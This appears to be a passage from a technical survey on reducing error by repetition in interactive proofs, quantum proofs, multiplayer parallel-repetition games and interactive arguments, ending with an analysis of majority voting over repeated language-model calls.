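Requiring every copy to succeed works for the graph protocol because an honest prover never fails. With completeness 2/3, an honest prover would pass all 20 copies only 0.03 per cent of the time. The verifier should instead accept if the share of successful copies exceeds a threshold between the soundness error s and the completeness c. If the threshold is halfway between them, the earlier formula for the number of runs applies with (c − s)/2 in place of g. For c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, reducing the error to one in a million again takes 249 copies.

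For true claims, the Chernoff bound applies directly, because an honest prover plays each copy separately. A cheating prover may base its answers in one copy on the messages in others. A majority rule gives it more ways to benefit from this, because it can lose some copies and still be accepted. Goldreich conjectures that playing each copy separately is still the best strategy under this rule. Molina had already proved this for non-quantum protocols and any threshold in *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2011), using semidefinite programming, a method of optimization over matrices.

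The game tree leads to the same result. Let F(p₁, ..., p_k) be the probability that at least t of k independent coins land heads, where coin j lands heads with probability p_j. Working backwards through the combined tree again shows that the value of each node is F applied to the values of its k parts.

1. At the end, every p_j is 0 or 1, and F is 1 exactly when at least t copies have succeeded.
2. Raising any p_j never lowers F, so the prover does best by maximizing the value of each copy separately.
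3. F is linear in each p_j when the others are fixed, and the verifier's messages are independent across copies. Averaging the values of F therefore gives the same result as applying F to the averages.

At the root, if a prover's best chance in one copy is p, its best chance of reaching the threshold is exactly the probability that k independent coin flips, each with probability p of heads, give enough heads to reach it.

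Goldreich's own proof does not require knowing the best strategy. It uses a version of the Chernoff bound that Alessandro Panconesi and Aravind Srinivasan published in 1997, which requires only that, for every set of m copies, the probability that all of them succeed is at most s^m. This condition follows from the result for the all-copies rule, since a prover facing only those m copies could simulate the verifier's side of the rest.

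To see why this is enough, let X_j be 1 if copy j succeeds and 0 otherwise. The original derivation used independence to evaluate the average of the product of the factors e^(tX_j). Since X_j is 0 or 1, each factor equals 1 + (e^t − 1)X_j. Multiplying out the k factors gives one term for every set of copies. For a set of m copies, the term is (e^t − 1)^m if they all succeed and 0 otherwise, so its average is at most (e^t − 1)^m · s^m. These bounds add up to (1 + (e^t − 1)s)^k, which is the exact average for independent copies that each succeed with probability s. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so if s = 1/2 − g, a majority of the k copies succeeds with probability at most exp(−2kg²).

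*Computational Complexity* also reports that every problem with an interactive proof has one with completeness exactly 1, so an honest prover never fails and no threshold is needed. The soundness error can't generally be made exactly 0. If no prover could ever fool the verifier, a written record of one successful conversation, including the verifier's coin flips, would prove the claim by itself. Every problem with such an interactive proof would then be in NP.

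### Quantum proofs

The class QMA (Quantum Merlin-Arthur) contains the problems for which a prover can send one quantum state, called a witness, that a verifier can check with a quantum computer. Completeness is at least 2/3 and soundness error is at most 1/3. Repeating the check is harder than in the classical case, because measuring a quantum state changes it and no procedure can copy an unknown one. The verifier can ask for many copies of the witness, but a cheating prover may send entangled states instead, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that those of separate states can't.

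*Quantum NP*, by Aharonov and Naveh, explains why entanglement doesn't help the prover here. The checks act on separate parts of the message, so we can treat them as if they took place one after another. The result of the first check may affect the state that the second receives, but the soundness condition covers every state, so the second check still accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. The argument for sequential repetition therefore applies, and polynomially many copies make both errors exponentially small. Chris Marriott and John Watrous later showed how to do this with a single copy of the witness, by running the check forwards and backwards.

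If the verifier also sends quantum messages, linking the copies can help the prover when it doesn't have to pass all of them. Gutoski (2009), in *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations*, shows that the best chance of passing all k copies is still p^k, where p is the best chance of passing one. Molina's thesis gives an example in which linking helps the prover pass at least one of two copies. In each copy, the verifier prepares two entangled qubits, sends one to the prover and measures both after the prover returns it. The prover passes a single copy with probability at most 0.85. If it plays two copies separately, it can pass at least one 98 per cent of the time, but if it processes the qubits from both copies together, it can pass exactly one every time.

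Threshold rules still reduce the error in such protocols. *Parallel repetition with a threshold in quantum interactive proofs* (Molina, 2020) combines Gutoski's theorem with the generalized Chernoff bound. If a prover can win a single copy with probability at most p, and the verifier requires wins in at least a fraction p + g of k copies, then any prover meets that threshold with probability at most exp(−2kg²).

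### How small the errors in QMA can be

For two decades it was unknown whether every QMA problem has a check with completeness exactly 1. Jeffery and Witteveen (2025) came close in *QMA = QMA1 with an infinite counter*. Their witness includes a counter and combines all its values in one quantum state, with weights that shrink exponentially as the values grow. The contributions to rejection from neighboring values cancel exactly, so an unlimited counter would make the completeness error zero. Cutting it off leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with the counter's largest value. Since r qubits can count up to about 2^r, the completeness error can be as small as 2^(−2^r) for any polynomial r, whereas ordinary repetition gives about 2^(−r).

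*Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) proves that no black-box method can do better. A black-box method may run the original check and its inverse, but it can't use knowledge of how the check works. The proof uses a verifier that can apply an unknown rotation by an angle θ. The verifier must reject if θ is exactly half a turn and accept if θ differs from half a turn by at least a fixed amount u.

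Suppose the witness has m qubits, so its states form a space of dimension q = 2^m, and the verifier calls the rotation t times. For each θ there are q basic witness states whose rejection probabilities determine those of all other witness states. The product of these q probabilities is a polynomial of degree at most 2tq in sin θ and cos θ.

If the completeness error is δ, then at every angle the verifier must accept, it rejects some witness with probability at most δ, so the product is at most δ. At half a turn, a soundness error of 1/3 makes every rejection probability at least 2/3, so the product is at least (2/3)^q. A polynomial of this degree can't rise by more than a factor of e^(16utq) from those angles to half a turn. So δ is at least (2/3)^q · e^(−16utq), which means it can't shrink faster than doubly exponentially in m.

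No black-box method can make the soundness error smaller than exponentially small, which is a much higher limit than the one for completeness. The proof uses the sum of the acceptance probabilities instead of a product, and the sum has degree only 2t, however large the witness is. The limits differ because completeness is defined by the existence of one good witness, while soundness has to hold for all states.

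Two preprints from September 2026 avoid the limit by using the internal structure of the check. Grewal and Rudolph (2026), in *QMA has perfect completeness*, rebuild the check from a small set of gates, so that the numbers describing its behavior are whole numbers divided by a known power of two. The prover can then send one of these numbers exactly. The verifier uses it to connect the end of a finite sequence of states back to its beginning, which removes the error left by cutting off Jeffery and Witteveen's counter. The result doesn't contradict the limit, because an arbitrary black box needn't have such exact numbers.

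*Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems* (Liu and Vidick, 2026) gives another proof and extends the result to quantum proofs with two messages. For QMA, the construction makes completeness exactly 1 but guarantees only a soundness error of at most 1 − 2^(−16). Because an honest prover no longer fails, the verifier can run many copies in parallel and require all of them to succeed. Bringing the soundness error below one in a million this way takes about 905,000 copies.

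## Where parallel repetition fails or works slowly

Parallel repetition is as effective as sequential repetition against a single prover with unlimited computing power. It can reduce error much more slowly against two or more provers who cannot communicate. It sometimes does not reduce error at all in interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

### Games with two players

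A verifier can check more claims by questioning two provers separately than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the other is asked. Rao (2010) notes in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound* that one round of questions to two provers is enough for every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

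For a fixed claim, such a protocol is a game. The verifier draws a pair of questions from a known distribution, sends one to each prover (or player), and applies a known rule to the two answers to decide whether the players win. The players can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions arrive. The value of the game is their best chance of winning, so for a false claim it is the soundness error. Sharing random bits doesn't raise the value, because a random strategy's chance of winning is an average over fixed strategies, and at least one of these does as well as the average.

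Complexity theorists first conjectured that if the best chance of winning one copy of a game is v, the chance of winning all of k parallel copies is at most v^k, as it is for a single prover. According to Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition*, Lance Fortnow found a counterexample in 1989. Two years later, Uriel Feige found a game in which the best chance of winning two parallel copies is the same as that of winning one.

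### Feige's agreement game

Alice and Bob each receive a random bit, x for Alice and y for Bob. They win if both name the same player and correctly state that player's bit. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) writes the four possible answers as A0, A1, B0 and B1, where A0 means "Alice has 0".

The value of one copy is 1/2. The players can reach it by always naming Alice, with Bob guessing that her bit is 0. Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025) show in *Guess your neighbor's input* that no strategy does better. With any fixed strategy, the players name the same player for zero, two or all four of the possible question pairs. If they match on at most two pairs, they win at most half the time. If they match on all four, they must always name the same player, because neither knows the other's bit. The other player then has to guess that player's bit and is right half the time.

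In two parallel copies, Alice receives x₁ and x₂, and Bob receives y₁ and y₂. In Feige's strategy, the players bet that x₁ = y₂. Both name Alice in the first copy and Bob in the second. Alice uses x₁ as her guess for y₂, and Bob uses y₂ as his guess for x₁.

| x₁ | y₂ | Copy 1 (Alice, Bob) | Copy 2 (Alice, Bob) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A0, A0 | B0, B0 | both won |
| 0 | 1 | A0, A1 | B0, B1 | both lost |
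| 1 | 0 | A1, A0 | B1, B0 | both lost |
| 1 | 1 | A1, A1 | B1, B1 | both won |

The players win both copies with probability 1/2, whereas playing each copy separately would give 1/4. Although the verifier draws the questions of the two copies independently, the players win either both copies or neither, because Bob's answer in copy 1 depends on his question in copy 2 and Alice's answer in copy 2 depends on her question in copy 1. They still win one copy on average, as they would by playing separately.

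Further copies do reduce the error. The players can group the copies in pairs and make one bet per pair, which wins all k copies with probability 2^(−k/2) when k is even. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no strategy does better, so getting the error below one in a million takes 40 copies instead of 20.

With three copies, the best chance is 5/16, compared with 1/4 for a linked pair plus one separate copy. The strategy links all three.

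1. In copy 1, both players name Alice. Bob guesses that x₁ is 1 if y₂ and y₃ are both 1, and otherwise that it is 0. He is right with probability 1/2.
2. In copy 2, both name Bob. Alice guesses that y₂ is 0 if x₁ and x₃ are both 0, and otherwise that it is 1. If they have won copy 1, she is right with probability 5/8.
3. In copy 3, if x₁ = 0, Alice names herself. Otherwise she names Bob and guesses that y₃ is 1. Bob names himself if y₂ and y₃ are both 1. Otherwise he names Alice and guesses that x₃ equals y₂. If they have won the first two copies, they always win this one.

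A computer search through all fixed strategies found none better. Schmidt and colleagues also show that players who share entangled quantum particles can win one copy with probability 9/16. With two copies, they can win both only half the time, so entanglement no longer helps.

### Raz's theorem and its improvements

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the chance of winning every copy nevertheless falls exponentially for any two-player game with a value below 1. Suppose that one copy has value 1 − ε and that each answer is at most c bits long. In Rao's statement of the theorem, the value of k copies is at most

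(1 − ε/2)^(α·ε³²·k/c),

where α is a positive constant that is the same for all games. Holenstein simplified the proof and replaced ε³² by ε². At ε = 1/2, this changes the factor from less than one in four billion to 1/4.

The main step of the proof is to show that if the players have won some of the copies, there is another copy that they win with probability only slightly above v. This holds because a win can strongly affect only a limited number of copies, even though in Feige's two-copy strategy winning the first copy guarantees winning the second. Learning that an event of probability p happened can change the distribution of the questions in each copy. The change in a copy is measured by the largest change in the probability of any event about its questions. Because the copies' questions are independent, the squares of these changes add up to at most log₂(1/p). For p = 1/1,000 this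 total is at most 10, so the average change among 100,000 copies is at most 0.01.

If the players could win one of these nearly unaffected copies, copy j, with probability well above v, they could use the same strategy to win a single game with probability above the maximum, v.

1. Each player treats the real question as the question for copy j.
2. The players use shared random bits to make up questions for the other copies, distributed as they would be after the assumed wins.
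3. Each player gives the answer that the strategy for k copies prescribes for copy j.

No strategy can win the single game with probability above v, so copy j can't be that easy. The second step is the difficult one because each player sees only one of the two real questions, yet they have to make up questions that fit together and agree on the answers in the copies they have supposedly won. Longer answers allow more possibilities, each with a smaller probability, which is why the bound depends on the length c.

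Holenstein also gives an explicit bound, in which N is the number of possible pairs of answers:

value of k copies ≤ (1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(k/log₂ N).

Feige's game has v = 1/2 and N = 16, so the bound guarantees an error below one in a million only after about 2.65 million copies, although 40 are enough. Holenstein did not try to find the best constant, but any general bound must depend on the number of possible answers. For infinitely many values of s, Feige and Oleg Verbitsky constructed a game with s possible answers in which the winning chance is at most 3/4 for one copy and still at least 1/8 for about log s/log log s copies.

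For projection games, Rao removed the answer length from the bound, which is (1 − ε/2)^(αεk) for k copies. In these games, the questions and one player's answer determine the only answer from the other player that can win. Projection games are important for proving that approximate solutions to some problems are hard to find. Under one form of the PCP theorem (for probabilistically checkable proofs), a logical formula can be turned into a two-player game in polynomial time. *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (Braverman and Minzer, 2026) describes this game as having value 1 if the formula has a solution and at most 0.99 otherwise. Parallel repetition keeps the first value at 1 and makes the second as small as desired, so even a very rough estimate of the value would show whether the formula has a solution.

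Rao also covers verifiers who don't require the players to win every copy. For every δ > 0, the probability of winning more than a fraction 1 − ε + δ of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. Physicists can use this to test for entanglement. In the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, each player receives a random bit and answers with a bit, and the answers must differ exactly when both questions are 1. Players without entanglement win at most 75 per cent of the time, while players with entangled particles can win about 85 per cent. If an experiment requires 80 per cent wins over many copies, entangled players almost always pass and players without entanglement almost always fail.

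### Raz's odd-cycle game

When ε is small, players who play each copy separately win all k copies with probability (1 − ε)^k, so they are likely to lose at least one copy once k is about 1/ε. Raz (2008) showed in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* that for some games, players can still have a good chance of winning every copy when k is about 1/ε². Many researchers had hoped that, apart from the effect of answer length, no strategy could do much better than playing the copies separately.

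In this game, the players claim that they can color the nodes of a cycle with two colors so that neighbors always differ. This is impossible if the number of nodes m is odd. Half the time, the verifier asks both players for the color of the same node and requires equal answers. Otherwise, it asks each player about one of two neighboring nodes and requires different answers. The players' best strategy is to agree on a coloring in which only one pair of neighbors has the same color. The verifier asks about that pair with probability 1/(2m), so the value of the game is 1 − 1/(2m).

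In k copies, the players can choose the bad edges after they see the questions. Each player knows that the other's node is at most one step away, so both want the bad edge to be on the far side of the cycle. Raz has each player draw the edge at random, with a probability that is highest opposite the player's own node and falls to about 1/m³ next to it. The draw is random because players who always chose the edge opposite their own node would choose different edges whenever their nodes differed, while moving the node by one step changes Raz's distribution only slightly.

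The players use a method from Holenstein to draw the same edges. They read a shared random string as a list of proposals, each with a possible choice of k edges and a random number between 0 and 1. Each player takes the first proposal whose number is at most the probability that player's own distribution gives to those edges. If the players' distributions are similar, they usually take the same proposal.

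For k copies, the two distributions differ by an amount proportional to √k/m instead of k/m, because the differences in separate copies partly cancel, as random errors do in an average. The players therefore win every copy with probability at least 1 − O(√k)/m. With m = 101, players who played each copy separately would probably lose at least one of 202 copies. With Raz's strategy, it would take on the order of m² copies, or about 10,000, before they would probably lose one.

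The odd-cycle game is a projection game, so the same example shows that Rao's bound for projection games has the best possible form. *Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games* extends the counterexample to a wide class of unique games, in which each player's answer determines the other's.

### Three or more players

With three or more players, the general theorem is much weaker. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (Mittal, 2025) reports that the only known bound for k copies of an arbitrary game is 1/α(k), where α is an inverse Ackermann function. α grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays in single digits for any practical number of copies.

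The bound comes from a theorem about strings of k symbols, each chosen from q possibilities. A line is a set of q strings made from a pattern with wildcards by replacing all the wildcards with each symbol in turn. For q = 3, the pattern 1\* gives the line 11, 12, 13, and the pattern \*\* gives 11, 22, 33. By the theorem, the largest share of all strings that a set can contain without including a line tends to zero as k grows. Verbitsky showed that the question tuples on which a given strategy wins every copy can't contain a line, so the chance of winning every copy also tends to zero.

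In the other direction, Mittal proves that for every q of at least 3, there is a q-player game with answers of unlimited length whose value for k copies exactly equals the largest share of strings that can be chosen without including a line. A better bound for all games, regardless of answer length, would therefore also improve the theorem about lines, and improving that theorem has been a hard problem in combinatorics for decades.

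In an older game with the same questions, the verifier sends 1 to one of three players, chosen at random, and 0 to the other two, who must answer with different bits. Three bits can't all differ from one another, so the value is 2/3. Feige showed that three parallel copies still have value 2/3, but other researchers later showed that the chance of winning every copy falls exponentially with the number of copies.

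Researchers first proved exponential bounds for connected games. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025) defines a game as connected if the verifier can get from any possible set of questions to any other by changing one player's question at a time, with every set along the way also possible. The standard example of a game that isn't connected is the GHZ game, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. The verifier picks 000, 011, 101 or 110 and sends one bit to each of the three players. Changing a single bit never turns one of these sets into another. To win, the players must give answers whose sum is even for 000 and odd for the other three.

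No fixed strategy can win on all four sets. Each player's answer to each question counts in two of the four sums, so the sums add up to an even number, but winning on all four sets would make the total odd. The value is 3/4. Holmgren and Raz (2020) proved that k copies of the GHZ game have value at most k^(−c) for some constant c > 0. Before that, only the inverse Ackermann bound was known. *Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet*, by Girish, Holmgren and colleagues, extended this kind of bound to all three-player games with binary questions and answers. Later work proved exponential bounds for the GHZ game, and *Parallel Repetition for 3-Player XOR Games* (2024) proved them for many related games.

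Braverman and Minzer proved exponential decay for all XOR games with a value below 1 and any number of players. In an XOR game, the answers are numbers modulo a prime, and the verifier checks only whether their sum is right for the questions asked. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to remove the players' strategies from the calculation. In the CHSH game, which illustrates the method, the players answer questions x and y with f(x) and g(y), and they win if f(x) + g(y) + xy is even. Let E be the average of (−1)^(f(x) + g(y) + xy). Then the chance of winning is (1 + E)/2.

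1. The inequality allows us to square E and remove f, at the cost of a second question y′ for Bob. This gives E² ≤ average of (−1)^(g(y) + g(y′) + x(y + y′)).
2. Squaring again with a second question x′ for Alice removes g. This gives E⁴ ≤ average of (−1)^((x + x′)(y + y′)).
3. The last exponent is odd with probability 1/4, so the average is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Hence E is at most 0.841 and the chance of winning at most 0.921.

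The true value is 0.75, but this weaker bound has the advantage of multiplying across copies. The chance of winning all k copies is an average over the 2^k sets of copies, where each set contributes the average of (−1) raised to the sum of its exponents. The same two steps bound the contribution of a set of j copies by 0.841^j, even if the answers in one copy depend on the questions in others. Averaging over all the sets shows that the chance of winning all k copies is at most 0.921^k.

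This direct approach doesn't work for every XOR game. Braverman and Minzer first convert a game into one that has twice as many players and is at least as easy to win. They then show that the new game has a proof of this kind if the original game's value is below 1. The second step uses results from quantum theory, which they report ChatGPT 6 helped them find.

### Interactive arguments

The game-tree proof for a single prover doesn't apply to interactive arguments, because a prover with limited computing power may be unable to find the best reply. A proof that repetition works for these arguments must instead show that an efficient attack on k copies would yield an efficient attack on one copy.

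In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor proved that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially in computationally sound protocols with three messages, where the prover sends the first and last. They also constructed, for every k, a four-message protocol in which k parallel copies are no sounder than one.

Haitner (2009) illustrates the attack with locked safes. In practice, the safes are commitments, which are encrypted messages that an efficient recipient can't read and the sender can't change later. A simplified protocol runs as follows.

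1. The verifier locks a random bit b in a safe and gives the safe to the prover.
2. The prover gives the verifier a safe containing a bit b′. It may not return the verifier's own safe.
3. The verifier sends the key to the first safe, which reveals b.
4. The prover sends the key to the second safe. The verifier accepts if b′ = b.

An honest prover has extra information that lets it pass every time. A cheating prover must choose b′ before it learns b, so it passes with probability 1/2.

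In two parallel copies, a cheating prover can swap the verifier's safes. It uses the safe containing b₂ from copy 2 as its own safe in copy 1, and the safe containing b₁ from copy 1 as its own in copy 2. The prover can't see inside either safe, but in step 3 the verifier sends it both keys. Each copy then accepts if b₁ = b₂, so the prover passes both with probability 1/2. As in Feige's game, the same guess about two random bits decides both copies. Sequential repetition prevents this attack because copy 1 ends before the verifier locks the safe for copy 2.

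The protocols of Bellare and colleagues get longer as k increases, so each one is a counterexample only for a number of copies fixed in advance. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) constructs a single eight-message protocol whose error stays above a fixed constant for every polynomial number of copies. Both constructions depend on cryptographic assumptions.

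### Why private coins cause the problem

Huang and Kalai stress in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) that the attack works only if the verifier sends messages that depend on its private coins. If the verifier sent only newly tossed coins, a message from another copy would be useless to the prover, which could toss coins itself.

The usual proof that repetition works also shows why. Suppose some prover passes all k copies too often. An attacker facing one real verifier can use this prover by playing the other k − 1 verifiers itself. Before sending each reply to the real verifier, the attacker simulates the rest of the conversation to check whether all the copies could still accept. If they couldn't, it returns the prover to its earlier state and tries other messages in the simulated copies.

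To run the conversation ahead, the attacker has to produce plausible future messages from the real verifier. This is easy in a public-coin protocol, where the verifier's messages are coin tosses. In a three-message protocol, the real verifier sends only one message, so after that the attacker has none left to produce. But in the protocol with safes, the next message is the key to a safe that the attacker can't open, so the method fails.

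### Haitner's repair

Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* avoids this problem with a small change to the verifier. In each of the m rounds of each copy, the verifier has a 1/m chance of stopping and accepting that copy. Otherwise it continues as before.

Accepting early makes a single copy slightly less sound. For m ≥ 2, the verifier reaches the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, which is at least 1/4, so an error of 1 − ε becomes at most 1 − ε/4. But accepting early also lets the attacker simulate the rest of the conversation by assuming that the real verifier stops after the current round, which is always possible and leaves no future messages to produce.

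The change also disrupts the exchange of safes. If the verifier in copy 1 stops before sending its key, the prover can't open the safe it used in copy 2. The prover then fails in copy 2 unless the verifier stops that copy early too.

Haitner proved that k parallel copies of the changed protocol have error about (1 − ε)^(εk/m⁴), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2021), in *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments*, improved this to (1 − ε)^(k/m). For ε = 1/2 and m = 8, this reduces the number of copies needed for an error of one in a million from about 164,000 to 160, compared with about 20 for public-coin protocols, again ignoring constants. Berman and colleagues also constructed a protocol for which random stopping does no better than their bound, so the factor m is unavoidable with this method.

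The improvement comes from a better way to compare the attacker's simulated conversations with real winning ones. Earlier proofs measured the largest difference in the probability of any event and added up these differences round by round. Berman and colleagues used a version of relative entropy, which is another measure of how much two distributions differ. Their version ignores very unlikely events and gives a tighter bound when added up over many rounds.

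### Provers with quantum computers

All these proofs return the prover to an earlier state, often many times. If the prover is a quantum computer, this is impossible in general, because reading its reply can change its state and the attacker can't keep a copy. Huang and Kalai study this case for protocols with a classical verifier and only classical messages.

Huang and Kalai start from an existing method that repairs the prover's state after a measurement. With the repaired state, the prover succeeds almost as often as before, but the state may contain information about earlier questions, which the prover could use to fail whenever the real verifier's question comes up again. Huang and Kalai prevent this by asking the prover many dummy questions, more than its memory can hold, so that it retains almost nothing about the real one.

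With this method they prove that the error falls exponentially for public-coin protocols with any polynomial number of messages. The exponent is proportional to k/m² for m messages, so long protocols need more copies than they do against classical provers. They also prove exponential decay for three-message protocols with private coins. An earlier result by Bostanci, Qian, Spooner and Yuen already covered quantum verifiers in this case. Both theorems also hold if the verifier requires only a certain share of the copies to succeed. For longer protocols with private coins, the verifier would again have to change the protocol, for example by stopping at random, but nobody has proved that this works against quantum provers.

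## Calling one AI model many times on the same question

A cheating prover can coordinate its answers because it sees the questions of every copy before it replies. An AI model that answers the same prompt in separate conversations can't do this, since nothing passes from one conversation to the next. Separate calls are therefore close to independent runs, but on some questions a single call may be no more likely to be right than wrong.

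### Where the randomness comes from

A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each token. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible token to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

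Greedy decoding gives the same answer on every call, so a vote over the calls has no effect. It also doesn't always return the answer the model gives most often when sampling. Suppose the first token starts one of three lines of reasoning. One has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to the right one. Greedy decoding follows the most probable line, so it is always wrong. A sampled call is right with probability 0.6, so a vote over many of them is almost always right. This kind of vote is called self-consistency, a name from a 2023 paper by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues.

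A positive temperature doesn't make calls independent if they share their random numbers. Two calls with the same prompt and the same seed for the random number generator normally return the same text. Calls also return the same text when a server stores an answer and sends it again. Independence also fails when later calls can read earlier answers, for example when a user repeats a question in the same conversation. The second prompt then contains the first answer, and the model may repeat it. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) lists hidden reuse of server state, feedback between calls and correlated random streams as possible violations of independence.

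### How close separate calls come to independence

The main reason to expect independence is that the sampling procedure uses new random numbers for each call. Measurements can show whether something in the software makes the calls dependent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used a public set of answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, to the 500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The set has five separate sessions, each with 256 answers per problem at temperature 0.8. If the calls in a session tended to succeed or fail together, a problem's success rate would vary more between sessions than it would if the calls were independent.

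The extra variation was tiny, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.0007 between two calls on the same problem (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). At that correlation, the average of 256 calls is as precise as the average of 217 independent ones. This result is for one small model in one setup, and a low correlation alone doesn't prove full independence, as the pairwise independent runs showed.

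Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, collected four batches of 32 answers per question from five open-weight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. For each batch in which the most common answer was wrong, they estimated the model's answer distribution from the other three batches and simulated independent draws from it. The simulated batches agreed on their wrong answers as strongly as the real ones did, for all five models on two benchmarks. The probability of the wrong answers was therefore enough to explain the agreement, without any influence between calls.

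For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the same simulation reproduced only 59 to 93 per cent of the agreement. But 53 people had each written their own prompts to get those answers, so the other batches didn't show the distribution of answers to the prompt being simulated. Zhang and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effect of different prompts from dependence between calls.

If the calls are independent, the Chernoff bound applies to each question separately. On a yes-or-no question that each call answers correctly with probability q(x) = 0.7, 173 calls bring the chance that the majority is wrong below one in a million. If q(x) = 0.4, 691 calls bring the chance that the majority is right below one in a million. So a near-unanimous vote shows which answer the model favors, but not whether that answer is right.

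### The accuracy of a vote over many questions

A majority of three calls is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 3q² − 2q³. The accuracy of the vote on a set of questions is the average of this quantity over the questions, each with its own q(x), and a similar formula applies to any other number of calls. As the number of calls grows, the accuracy approaches the share of questions with q(x) above 1/2. (Questions with q(x) exactly 1/2 count half.)

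The next table compares three sets of yes-or-no questions on which a single call is right 70 per cent of the time.

| Calls in the vote | q = 0.7 on every question | q = 1 on 70%, q = 0 on 30% | q = 0.9 on 60%, q = 0.4 on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.700 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.608 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

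Only the first set behaves like a BPP algorithm. In the third, voting helps at first because accuracy on the questions with q = 0.9 quickly rises close to its maximum, while accuracy on those with q = 0.4 falls slowly. By 11 calls, the losses outweigh the gains. Someone who tried only three and five calls would see an improvement and could easily conclude that more calls would not hurt accuracy.

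The sets also differ in how often two calls on the same question are both right. Across all the questions, the correlation between the results of two such calls is 0 in the first set, 1 in the second and 0.29 in the third. If one call is right, the question is probably easy, so another call is likely to be right too, even though the calls don't influence each other. In the MATH-500 answers, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 across questions, compared with 0.0007 within a question. When measuring a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, adding questions therefore helps much more than adding calls per question, which helps little.

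### What two calls per question reveal

A second call on each question can distinguish the three sets, even though their benchmark scores are the same. Both calls are right with probability q², so the share of questions on which both are right estimates the average of q². In the third set, both calls are right on 55 per cent of the questions, only one is right on 30 per cent, and both are wrong on 15 per cent.

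Liu shows how much these shares reveal about larger votes. Let μ be the average of q and ν the average of q². The accuracy of three votes is 3ν minus twice the average of q³, so only the average of q³ is missing. For any number a, the quantity q(q − a)² is never negative, and therefore neither is its average. Multiplying out shows that the average of q³ is at least 2aν − a²μ. The best choice is a = ν/μ, which gives ν²/μ. A similar argument with (1 − q)(q − b)² bounds the average of q³ from above. Together they give

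ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) ≤ accuracy of three votes ≤ 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

For the third set, μ = 0.7 and ν = 0.55, so the accuracy of three votes must lie between 0.700 and 0.786. The true value is 0.724. Three votes are certain to beat one whenever two calls disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong. Here they disagree 30 per cent of the time and are both wrong 15 per cent of the time, which is exactly twice as often, so μ and ν alone show only that three votes are at least as accurate as one call.

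Two calls give much less information about the limit. A set with q = 1 on 40 per cent of the questions and q = 0.5 on the rest would produce the same shares of agreement and disagreement. The limit would be 1 if the second group's q were slightly above 0.5 and 0.40 if it were slightly below, and no practical number of paired calls could distinguish the two cases.

Liu tested the method on yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts with three open-weight models, Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. In one setting, Llama judged at temperature 2 whether two questions meant the same thing. Liu used two calls on each of 6,144 pairs to predict that three votes would raise accuracy by at least 0.70 percentage points. When Liu made a third call on 1,024 of the pairs, three votes raised accuracy by 3.22 points. For Qwen at temperature 0.2 on another task, the two calls disagreed on about 0.6 per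 cent of the examples. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, so Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 points after allowing for sampling error.

The same data show that single-call accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy after voting. With one call, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at temperature 0.2, but with five votes it was 1.04 points more accurate. On the task with pairs of questions, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 made single calls less accurate, but five votes then improved accuracy by 2.57 points instead of reducing it by 0.06. A higher temperature turns some persistent errors into occasional ones, which a vote can remove.

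### When the right answer only has to be the most common

On questions with more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can succeed even if q(x) is well below 1/2. Let d be the difference between q(x) and the probability of the most common wrong answer. Each call changes the right answer's lead over that wrong answer by 1, 0 or −1, and by d on average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the right answer is not ahead after k calls by exp(−kd²/2). If the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the bound falls below one in a million after 2,764 calls. A union bound extends the argument to the other wrong answers.

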